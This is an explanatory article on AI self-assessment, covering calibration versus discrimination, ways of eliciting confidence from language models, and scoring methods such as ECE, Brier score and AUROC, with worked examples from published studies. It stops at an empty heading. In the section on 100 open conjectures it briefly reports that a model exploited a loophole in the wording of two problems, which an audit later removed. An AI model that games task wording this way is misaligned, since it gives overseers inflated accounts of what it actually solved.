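# How well AI models predict and judge their own performance

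## What self-assessment is and how it was linked to general intelligence

Self-assessment is an AI model's ability to estimate before a task how likely it is to succeed, and to judge afterwards how well it did. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, will give such an estimate as a number when asked. The number is not necessarily accurate, and its accuracy can matter a great deal.

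Suppose a programmer wants an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, to fix a bug in a large codebase. Before opening any file, the agent estimates an 80% chance that it will fix the bug. The programmer has to decide whether to leave it running alone overnight. If about eight in ten jobs with that estimate succeed, and a failed job takes an hour to clean up, leaving it alone is probably sensible. If the agent gives 80% for nearly every job, including the kinds it almost always fails, the programmer would do better to ignore the estimate. Commercial tools already offer such estimates. Cognition's announcement *Devin 2.1* describes confidence scores that users of its coding agent, Devin, can request for a whole list of issues before work starts. Tasks with a green score were twice as likely as tasks with a red one to end in a merged change,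 meaning code that was added to the project.

### The definition in "Levels of AGI"

Self-assessment entered the discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, through a position paper from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed ranking AI systems by performance (how well they do a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). Its section on how one might test for AGI includes a sub-skill called model calibration, a model's ability to "proactively anticipate and retroactively evaluate" its own performance on particular tasks.

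Morris and colleagues call metacognitive capabilities "key prerequisites" for generality, where metacognition means knowledge of one's own cognitive processes and the ability to monitor and control them. They give two examples, learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a human for clarification or help. Knowing when to ask for help would include an awareness of the limits of the model's own abilities, since a coding agent that cannot tell which jobs it can do has no basis for deciding which ones to ask about. They write that this awareness "relates to the sub-skill of model calibration".

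The links in this chain differ in strength. Metacognition is a prerequisite, awareness of limits is a part of knowing when to ask, and calibration only "relates to" that awareness. Morris and colleagues hold that learning new skills is essential to generality because nobody can optimise a system in advance for every possible use. But they say a system should ask for help because this is needed for alignment (keeping a system's behaviour in line with what people intend) and for good interaction between people and machines.

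They use that second justification again in their scale of autonomy, which runs from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent", a fully autonomous system. They suggest that the upper levels may work well only if the system is strong in certain metacognitive abilities, including learning when to ask a human for help. The programmer's overnight decision is a small example of the same problem.

Morris and colleagues (2023) take the term calibration from a benchmark project, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang and colleagues, 2022), which uses it more narrowly, for the probabilities a model attaches to single predictions. If a well-calibrated model labels 1,000 sentences as toxic, each with probability 0.7, around 700 of them should be toxic. Morris and colleagues extend the term to whole tasks and include estimates made before the attempt as well as after it.

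### Where the 2026 framework puts it

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark. In March 2026, a Google DeepMind group that included some of the same people described in more detail what a benchmark should cover. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties taken from research on human cognition. One of them is metacognition, which the paper splits into knowledge, monitoring and control. All three include skills related to the single sub-skill from 2023.

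Metacognitive knowledge includes "knowledge of limitations", which is knowledge of one's own capabilities and limitations in general. For a coding agent, an example might be that it generally does badly on programs with many parallel threads. Monitoring includes "confidence calibration", which Burnell and colleagues define as the ability to estimate accurately how likely an action is to succeed or a response is to be correct. This estimate concerns a specific case, such as how likely the agent is to fix a particular bug in a particular codebase. Monitoring also includes error monitoring, the ability to notice that an error has occurred. Error correction belongs to control because it changes what the system does next.

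A system can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an agent might accurately describe its general weaknesses but still estimate an 80% chance of success on a task that involves one of them.

Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that the ten faculties are important for general intelligence, and they want each one tested against a representative sample of adults. Tests of metacognition were largely missing. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement that accompanied the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named metacognition among the five abilities with the largest evaluation gap and offered $200,000 in prizes for new evaluations of those abilities.

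### The psychology behind the terms

Most of this vocabulary comes from the study of human memory. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, ran two small experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, on the feeling of knowing something one cannot recall. When participants could not recall an item, they predicted whether they would recognise it, and their predictions were fairly accurate. The child psychologist John Flavell introduced the terms metamemory and metacognition in the following decade, according to the article on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS).

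The division into monitoring and control goes back to Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They distinguish an object level, where remembering or problem-solving happens, from a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow in the other direction. They compare the two to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. *On the proposed role of metacognition in environment learning* gives the example of a language student who looks at the pair *bike*–*vélo*, judges that they probably won't remember the French word in the exam (monitoring), and so studies the pair again (control).

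Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A coding agent that estimates a 30% chance that its finished patch is correct, then submits the patch anyway, is in much the same position. Its monitoring may be excellent, but the programmer gains nothing from it unless somebody reads the estimate.

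When control does depend on monitoring, errors in monitoring carry over into control. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which college students had unlimited time to study each item and were told to continue until they were sure they would get it right on an upcoming test. They then recalled 49% of the items. The students studied each item in only one session, so the result may not hold for people who return to the material several times.

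Psychologists also sort self-assessments by when a person makes them and about what. Confidence in an answer already given is retrospective. Among prospective judgements, Nelson and Narens distinguish the following:

- An ease-of-learning judgement comes before any study and predicts what will be easy or hard to learn.
- A judgement of learning concerns an item that the person can recall now, and predicts whether they will still recall it in a later test.
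- A feeling of knowing concerns an item that the person cannot recall now. It is a judgement about whether they know it all the same, or will remember it later.

Nelson and Narens report that the three kinds of judgement do not correlate highly with each other, and conclude that they may monitor somewhat different aspects of memory. Somebody who is good at one may therefore not be good at the others. With models, readers can easily mistake a good result on one kind of self-assessment for a good result on self-assessment in general.

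### Before and after, answers and tasks

A model can make a prospective judgement, or forecast, before it attempts a task, and a retrospective, or after-the-fact, judgement once the answer or the work exists. Both are confidence estimates, meaning probabilities from 0 to 1 that a model gives for its own success on a task or for the correctness of its answer. The coding agent's 0.8 is a forecast. If the agent then writes a patch, runs the project's tests, sees two fail and lowers its estimate to 0.3, the new figure is an after-the-fact judgement.

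The forecast and the later judgment rest on different evidence. For the forecast, the agent has a description of the bug and whatever it learned in training about bugs of that type and its own record with them. Afterwards, it also has the patch and the error messages. In humans, studies of patients summarised in the OECS article suggest that partly different regions of the prefrontal cortex support predictive and retrospective confidence.

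Confidence in an answer also differs from confidence in finishing a task. The first concerns a single output, such as whether a function takes two arguments or three. The second covers a long series of outputs and the environment in which they take effect. Suppose that fixing the bug takes twenty steps and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent and no mistake can be repaired, the chance of finishing is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Real agents do repair mistakes, and their errors tend to cluster, so this figure shouldn't be used as a forecast. But it shows how an agent could be justifiably confident in every step and still overconfident about the whole task. Burnell and colleagues use a single entry for both predicting whether actions will succeed and judging whether responses are correct, but a test of one doesn't necessarily test the other.

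### Calibration and discrimination

Research on confidence mostly uses the word "calibration" more narrowly than Morris and colleagues did. In the narrow sense, estimates are calibrated when they match how often tasks succeed, so that about 80% of the tasks given an 80% chance of success do succeed. Discrimination, which psychologists often call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the estimates separate the tasks that succeed from those that fail, however high or low the estimates are overall.

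Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, show that someone can do well on one of the two and badly on the other. Their example is an invented person who takes a general-knowledge test. She gets 60% of the questions right, and gives 90% confidence to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her confidence is far too high, but it perfectly separates her right answers from her wrong ones. The table compares her pattern with three others, for imaginary agents that each attempt 100 tasks and succeed on 60. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. This is usually called AUROC; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

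| Estimates the agent gives | Calibration | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every task | Perfect | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for every task | Too high by 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the 60 successes, 0.8 for the 40 failures | Too high by 0.26 on average | 1 |
| 0.9 for 60 tasks, of which 54 succeed; 0.15 for the other 40, of which 6 succeed | Perfect | 0.88 |

Which property matters more depends on the decision. A programmer with twenty open bugs, and time to supervise the agent on five of them, needs discrimination. The agent in the third row would do very well here, since anyone who had seen its record would distrust its 0.8s. A programmer with one bug and a fixed tolerance for risk needs calibration, so that tasks given an 80% chance of success succeed about 80% of the time. Cognition's figure for Devin measures only discrimination. Green tasks could be twice as likely to succeed as red ones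 because the rates are 80% and 40%, or because they are 20% and 10%, and the programmer would want to know which before leaving the agent unsupervised.

Measurements on real systems show the same separation. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which was overconfident on multiple-choice questions but had an AUROC of 0.778. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting false statements in model outputs, reports the reverse. The best-calibrated method had an average gap of 0.083 between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, but an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than chance.

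Neither property means the model is good at the task. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

### No implication about consciousness

Every quantity in the table is calculated from the estimates and the outcomes. Calibration is therefore a property of behaviour, like a weather forecaster's record on rain, and finding it in a model does not show whether the model is conscious or feels doubt. The proposals for AGI also focus on behaviour. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do and state that consciousness is not a necessary precursor, while Burnell and colleagues leave open which mechanisms a system uses. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), also concludes that metacognition does not necessarily require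 consciousness, but notes a continuing debate over whether models have metacognition or only imitate it.

Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained, and did not assume that the reports were accurate. Later work with infants did not rely on verbal reports. The OECS article describes a study in which 20-month-olds, too young to talk about their mental states, turned to a caregiver for help selectively, when they could not remember where a toy was.

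Fleming and Lau warn against inferring awareness from such measures, even in adults. Some patients with blindsight, who respond to things they do not consciously see, develop a hunch that a stimulus is there. This hunch can raise their discrimination above chance, although they report no visual experience of the stimulus. Poor discrimination does not show that experience is absent either, since a person with a vivid hallucination may be highly confident and wrong.

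## Defining success and obtaining the model's estimate

A test of self-assessment starts by defining the event the model will forecast. "The agent will fix the bug" could mean that the patch the agent has just written is correct, that one attempt will succeed, or that at least one of five attempts will. These events have different probabilities, so a model that estimates one of them accurately will look badly calibrated if the tester scores it against another.

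### Choosing the event

Suppose an agent tries to fix the same bug five times, starting afresh each time, and succeeds twice. It counts as capable of fixing the bug under an any-correct rule, which requires at least one success, but not under a majority rule, which requires at least three. The right forecast also depends on the rule. If the agent's long-run success rate on this bug is 40%, the right forecast is 0.4 for a single attempt, 1 − 0.6^5, or about 0.92, for at least one success in five independent attempts, and about 0.32 for at least three.

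Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used both rules to study models that decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. They sampled five answers to each question. One correct answer counted as success in open-ended mathematics, but they required three for multiple-choice science questions, where a guess is more likely to be right. With ten options per question, for example, a model that guesses at random has a 41% chance of getting at least one of five answers right, but less than a 1% chance of getting at least three right.

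The best event to test probably depends on what the user is going to do. A programmer who can run the agent many times and reliably pick out a good patch cares about the chance of at least one success, while one who will run it once overnight cares about the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured both on 100 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, succeeded in 42% of single attempts but solved 85% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. An average forecast of 85% would be right for at least one success in 32 attempts but 43 percentage points too high for a single attempt.

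### Measuring the success rate

One run of a task shows only a success or a failure. Averaged over a large set of tasks, single runs are enough to check whether tasks the model gave a 0.4 chance of success succeed about 40% of the time. But they can't show whether 0.4 was a good estimate for a particular task, or separate tasks the model always solves from those it solves occasionally. Both require many runs of each task. If the true success rate is 40%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 22 percentage points with five runs and 9 with 32.

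This noise also affects labels such as "capable". Yang and colleagues estimated that repeating their measurement on an unchanged model would flip 5.4% of the labels.

Suvarna and colleagues ran each attempt in a fresh copy of the environment so that earlier attempts could not affect later ones. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. With only one attempt, a failure by Qwen3.5-9B could have been mistaken for bad luck.

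A person or program also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Suppose a model gives 80% to a set of answers and 80% of them are right. If the grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten, the measured success rate is 72%, and a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by 8 points. A grader that accepts wrong answers has the opposite effect. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to judge whether each answer was equivalent to the reference answer, so that correct answers with different wording wouldn't be rejected. This reduces one kind of error, but the judging model can make its own mistakes, so it is worth checking a sample by hand. For coding tasks the grader is usually a set of tests, and a patch can pass them all while breaking something they don't cover.

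### Ways of obtaining an estimate

Researchers have several ways to get an estimate from a model or about it. Only some of them work before an attempt.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Possible before an attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Text only | One short reply | Yes |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | Almost none | No |
| Agreement among sampled answers | Text only | Several more full answers | No |
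| Probe on internal activations | The model's internals | Questions with known outcomes for training, then almost none | Yes |
| Choice with stakes | Text only | One short reply for each set of stakes | Yes |

### Stated numbers

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, did this with five models of the time on eight sets of questions. The models mostly gave values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, which the researchers suggest may imitate the way people talk about confidence. With so few distinct values, many right and wrong answers received the same percentage. When prompted to reason step by step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, GPT-4 gave 100% to every answer. It got 93.6% of them right, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 6.4 percentage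 points, but identical estimates couldn't help identify the wrong answers.

The wording of the request also affects calibration. Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT science exam questions in several ways and measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and success rate over groups of similar estimates. When the model gave one answer and its probability together, the error was 0.234. When it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the one it rated most probable, the error fell to 0.065. When it answered first and stated a probability in a second turn, the error was 0.340. Calibration error therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so it is risky to compare models that were given different prompts.

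Tian and colleagues compare the benefit of asking for several guesses to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Xiong and colleagues found that no wording worked best on every dataset. Asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5, while the most consistent gains for GPT-4 came from showing the model its answer in a new conversation and asking how likely it was to be correct.

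### Token probabilities, P(True) and P(IK)

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but some commercial services don't disclose the probabilities. The result also depends as much on the wording as on the content. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but each gets only part of that answer's total probability. A false sentence can also have a high probability if each word follows naturally from the last, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from Xiong and colleagues.

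One way round this is to turn the judgement itself into a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of which had not been trained to act as assistants. They first found that the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options of multiple-choice questions, but that both accuracy and calibration got worse when the last option was replaced with "none of the above".

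The models then judged their own free-form answers. The model answers a question, is shown its answer again and has to say whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability it gives to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, particularly on tasks with short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than answers overall.

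P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a forecast of whether the model will answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then added an output to the model and trained the model to predict the share of correct answers. If 20 of the 30 were correct, the target was two-thirds.

A high success rate doesn't always reflect knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked to name a composite number (a whole number with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random would succeed about three-quarters of the time.

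P(IK) worked well on new trivia questions. The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's results on other tasks, including the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. A lower score is better, and a constant estimate of 0.5 scores 0.25 when every outcome is 0 or 1. The wider training covered every task in the table except GSM8K.

| Task | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, wider training | Brier score, trivia training | Brier score, wider training |
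|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model could rank arithmetic problems very well by how likely it was to solve them, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On story completion, P(IK) was low for nearly every question, and the Brier score was much worse than a constant 0.5 would give. The model was usually underconfident on new tasks. Training on more kinds of task improved the results on GSM8K, which was still new to the model, but the model was overconfident there. A model trained to forecast its performance on one kind of task may therefore give poorly calibrated probabilities on another.

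Most models that people use have since gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. This can distort token probabilities, and Tian and colleagues found that the confidence a model states as a number was usually better calibrated. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.068 with stated numbers and 0.140 with its answer probabilities. The advantage was less consistent for Llama 2, an open model.

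The second figure actually compares stated numbers with agreement among samples. Many of the models were closed, so Tian and colleagues estimated answer probabilities by sampling ten answers and counting how often the most common one appeared. Xiong and colleagues did compare text-only methods with methods that use internal probabilities, and found the latter somewhat better at discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 in one comparison. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns calibration and the second concerns discrimination.

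### Agreement among sampled answers

A model that gives the same answer every time is more likely to be right than one that gives five different answers. The estimate is therefore the share of M further samples that match the original answer. On GSM8K, Xiong and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.548 using the model's stated confidence to 0.927 using agreement among five samples. On professional law questions, the gain was much smaller, from 0.522 to 0.656. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the benefit levels off.

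Numerical answers are easy to match, but sentences are harder. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a language model or a specialised program finds that each implies the other. Semantic entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group and the sum runs over the groups. In the simplest version, p is the group's share of the samples, so the method needs only the model's text output. Ten differently worded answers that all mean "Paris" give an entropy of 0. Seven that mean "Paris" and three that mean "Lyon" give about 0.61 with natural logarithms.

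Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats different phrasings as different answers, reached 0.691, and P(True) reached 0.698. Semantic entropy ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but an entropy of 0.61 doesn't translate directly into a chance of success.

Agreement between samples doesn't show that an answer is correct when a model makes the same mistake every time. If the model has learned a common misconception, all ten samples may repeat it, giving an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors, where the answer changes from one sample to the next. The method can also group answers wrongly. When some answers about the launch of a television service gave the full date and others only the year, it put them in separate groups and wrongly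 indicated uncertainty.

Extra samples may not be worth the added computation. Yang and colleagues compared several signals on mathematics questions with Qwen3-4B, using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the questions the model can solve and those it can't. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75. The lowest token probability in one answer, which takes almost no extra computation, scored 0.76. The added computation is a bigger obstacle for a coding agent, because five samples mean five complete attempts at the job.

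### Probes that see only the question

While a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that detects information in them. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of six open models at the last token of each question, before the models began to answer. They then let the models answer and graded the results.

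Their probe averages the model's activations over questions it got right, μ_true, and over questions it got wrong, μ_false. The difference, w = μ_true − μ_false, gives the direction from wrong to right. For a new question with activations h, the score (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖ measures how far h lies towards the "right" side of μ, the midpoint of the two averages. As few as 160 questions with known outcomes were enough for solid results, and applying the probe takes far less computing than writing an answer.

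Probes sometimes predicted a model's success much better than its stated confidence did. For Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5 on trivia and on three sets of factual questions about cities, people and Olympic medals. A probe trained only on trivia reached between 0.68 and 0.80 on the same questions, so the model contained information about likely success that was almost entirely missing from its stated numbers. On simple arithmetic, however, stated confidence did better than the probe for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.835.

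On GSM8K the trivia-trained probe fell to between 0.50 and 0.60. Probes did reasonably well when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset, so the activations held some useful information, but the direction learned from trivia didn't transfer. Directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly unrelated to each other, which suggests that some of them reflected peculiarities of the dataset they came from. For instance, a probe might learn that the model tends to get questions about small towns wrong.

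The scores are also rankings, not probabilities. Each question's label came from a single answer generated with randomness turned off, which the researchers acknowledge is a limitation. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

### Choices with stakes

A tester can also offer the model a bet on its success instead of asking for a probability. If the model gains G for success and loses L for failure, accepting has a positive expected value when the chance of success is above L/(G + L). This threshold is 0.5 when G and L are equal, and 0.8 when L is four times G. One choice shows only whether the model's estimate is above or below the threshold, so a tester who wants a more precise estimate has to vary the stakes.

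In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts for coding tasks, with a gain of $1 for success and a loss of $1 for failure. They also asked the models to state their probability of success. As Claude Sonnet 3.5 experienced successes and failures, it accepted far fewer contracts, but its stated probabilities fell only slightly. The researchers interpret this as risk aversion. Inferring the model's confidence from its choices alone would have suggested a much larger drop than its stated probabilities showed.

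A model's choices are still a useful check on its self-reports. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes game-like tests by Ackerman, modelled on animal research. The tests measure whether a model acts on what it knows, without requiring it to report anything.

### Hidden reasoning, shared context and saying yes

Many recent models write out long reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they reply. If a tester asks such a model how likely it is to write a certain Python function correctly, it can write the function in its hidden reasoning, check it and then answer 95%. The tester would then be recording a judgement of finished work as a forecast. Barkan and colleagues avoided this on single-step tasks by setting the models' reasoning budget to zero. The disadvantage is that people may well leave reasoning on when using the same model for real work. The risk that a model will solve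 the task before giving its estimate is smaller for long agent tasks, where it can't see the files or test results until it starts to act.

A model that judges its answer in the same conversation in which it gave it may simply support what it has already written. Kadavath and colleagues observed that models tend to find their own samples more plausible. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) therefore put a factual question and the question of whether the model knows the answer in separate contexts. However, the model then can't use anything it noticed while working out its answer.

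Park and colleagues asked for a yes or no, partly to avoid the habits people show with graded scales, such as staying near the middle. For a finer measure, they divided the token probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". But a yes-or-no question can overstate the self-knowledge of a model that nearly always says yes. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the trivia questions correctly and said it knew the answer to 96.3% of them. Its self-reports matched its results 90.7% of the time, the highest figure of the three commercial models tested, but saying yes to every question would have matched 92.7% of the time.

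## Scoring the estimates against the outcomes

After the attempts, the tester has the model's estimate for each task and an outcome of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Several scores summarise how well the two agree, and the same model can do well on one score and badly on another. In a recent test on unsolved mathematics problems, for example, the model's estimates were far too high, but they seem to have carried some information about which problems it would solve.

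### One hundred open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes and spaces. The model had to choose conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. Half had to be little known and half moderately well known. On 12 August 2026, it gave each conjecture a probability of success between 0.50 and 0.99.

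Over the next three weeks the model worked on all 100, using web search, numerical computation and several copies of itself in parallel. A solution counted only after a separate copy of the model had checked it. Every accepted solution also has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Some of the Lean proofs assume certain geometric facts because Lean's mathematical library doesn't yet cover them.

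An audit then removed 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts. The model had found two of these while drawing up the list, and the other six were in published work. Three more problems had no clear true-or-false statement. The model had exploited a loophole in the wording of the last two. One statement allowed a parameter to be zero, so its central equation could impose no condition. The model solved 9 of the 87 remaining problems. The 78 failures include three problems that other people's work settled after the forecasts.

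These exclusions make little difference to the main result. With all 100 problems and all 13 answers counted, the success rate is 13% and the mean estimate 62%. Other features of the design matter more:

- The list has no estimates below 50%, so the study can't show whether the model recognises problems that are beyond it.
- Some problems are closely related. One argument solved two of them and another solved three, so the nine successes rest on about six separate arguments.
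- Khaitan and colleagues tested only one model, in one field.
- The model had no fixed budget for each problem. If it worked harder on the problems it had rated highly, that alone could have made its ratings look more informative.

### Overconfidence and expected calibration error

Khaitan and colleagues grouped the 87 estimates into five bands. The last column gives the mean estimate minus the success rate.

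| Estimate | Problems | Solved | Mean estimate | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |

Write p for an estimate, y for its outcome and N for the number of tasks. A bar means an average, so p̄ is the mean estimate and ȳ is the base rate, the share of tasks that succeeded. The simplest score is overconfidence:

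Overconfidence = p̄ − ȳ

The estimates add up to about 53.7, which is how many problems the model would be expected to solve if its probabilities were right. Dividing that by the 87 problems gives a mean estimate of 0.617. The model solved 9 of them, a base rate of 0.103. Its overconfidence is the difference between the mean estimate and the base rate, which is 0.513 when calculated from the unrounded values.

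The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gaps, ignoring their signs and giving larger bands more weight. With n_b problems in band b:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

For the conjectures, the ECE is (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87, or 0.513. It equals the overconfidence because the model was overconfident in every band. When a model is overconfident in some bands and underconfident in others, the errors partly cancel in the overconfidence but not in the ECE.

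In the LifeEval test from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model guesses the age at which a person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the true probability from US life tables. Across 11 models, average confidence for the one-year range was 34.2%, against a true probability of 9.6%. For the 20-year range it was 80.5%, against 92.0%. GPT-o3 had an average confidence of 54.1% and an average true probability of 54.2%, so its overconfidence was almost zero, but its ECE was 0.029.

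A reliability diagram shows the direction of the error in each band. Each band is one point, with its mean estimate on the horizontal axis and its success rate on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. For the conjectures, all five points are far below the diagonal, but the first four rise from left to right. The fifth drops to zero, though it represents a single problem, which the model reduced to a set of inequalities it could not prove.

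### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score works on individual tasks, so it needs no bands:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p − y)²

A problem rated 0.85 adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the sum if the model solves it and 0.85², or 0.7225, if it doesn't. The model scored 0.351 on the 87 problems. Stating 0.5 for every problem would have given a better score, 0.25.

A poor Brier score can come from bad calibration, bad discrimination or both. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them:

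Brier score ≈ reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = Σ (n_b/N) · (p̄_b − ȳ_b)²

Resolution = Σ (n_b/N) · (ȳ_b − ȳ)²

Uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good. Resolution measures how far the success rates of the bands differ from the overall success rate. It is high when the estimates sort tasks into groups with very different chances of success. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, so the model's estimates don't affect it.

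| Estimate | n_b × (gap)² | n_b × (success rate − 0.103)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 9.57 | 0.13 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 6.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 5.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 1.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Total | 23.24 | 0.87 |
| Total divided by 87 | 0.267 (reliability) | 0.010 (resolution) |

Uncertainty is 0.103 × 0.897, or 0.093. Combining the parts gives 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350, which is 0.001 below the actual score. The two differ because the formula treats every estimate in a band as equal to the band's average, even though problems rated 0.80 and 0.85, for example, share a band. The exact score also depends on how widely estimates vary within each band and whether higher estimates there go with more frequent success.

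Most of the model's score comes from miscalibration, which is fairly easy to correct. If a tester replaced each estimate with the success rate of its band, reliability would fall to zero and the score to about 0.083. That figure is optimistic, since the correction uses the same outcomes it is scored on. The tester could get a fairer figure by working out the correction on some problems and applying it to others. The correction doesn't increase resolution, because the bands still contain the same problems.

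### AUROC and the highest-rated problems

The formula for AUROC, the measure of discrimination, is:

AUROC = P(p_success > p_failure) + ½ · P(p_success = p_failure)

With 9 successes and 78 failures there are 702 pairs to compare. The bands give a good approximation. Take a success rated between 0.80 and 0.89. It ranks above the 72 failures in the three lower bands, ties with the 5 in its own band and ranks below the one in the top band, for a total of 74.5. Adding up the nine successes in this way gives:

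3 × 74.5 + 3 × 65 + 1 × 49 + 2 × 20 = 507.5

Dividing by 702 gives 0.723. Using the exact estimates, which also rank problems within each band, gives 0.714, so a solved problem received a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. Subtracting 0.4 from each estimate would have made the model much better calibrated but left its AUROC at 0.714.

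Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher (23.5%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). The first rate is 3.3 times the second. This ratio is easier to interpret than an AUROC, but it is based on only four successes in the higher-rated group. If nine successes fell at random among 87 problems, at least four would land in a given group of 17 about 7% of the time. Khaitan and colleagues suggest that attempting only the highest-rated problems would have used computation more efficiently, but they concede in an appendix that the study doesn't establish this, because the model may have put unequal effort into different problems.

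### The same estimate for every problem

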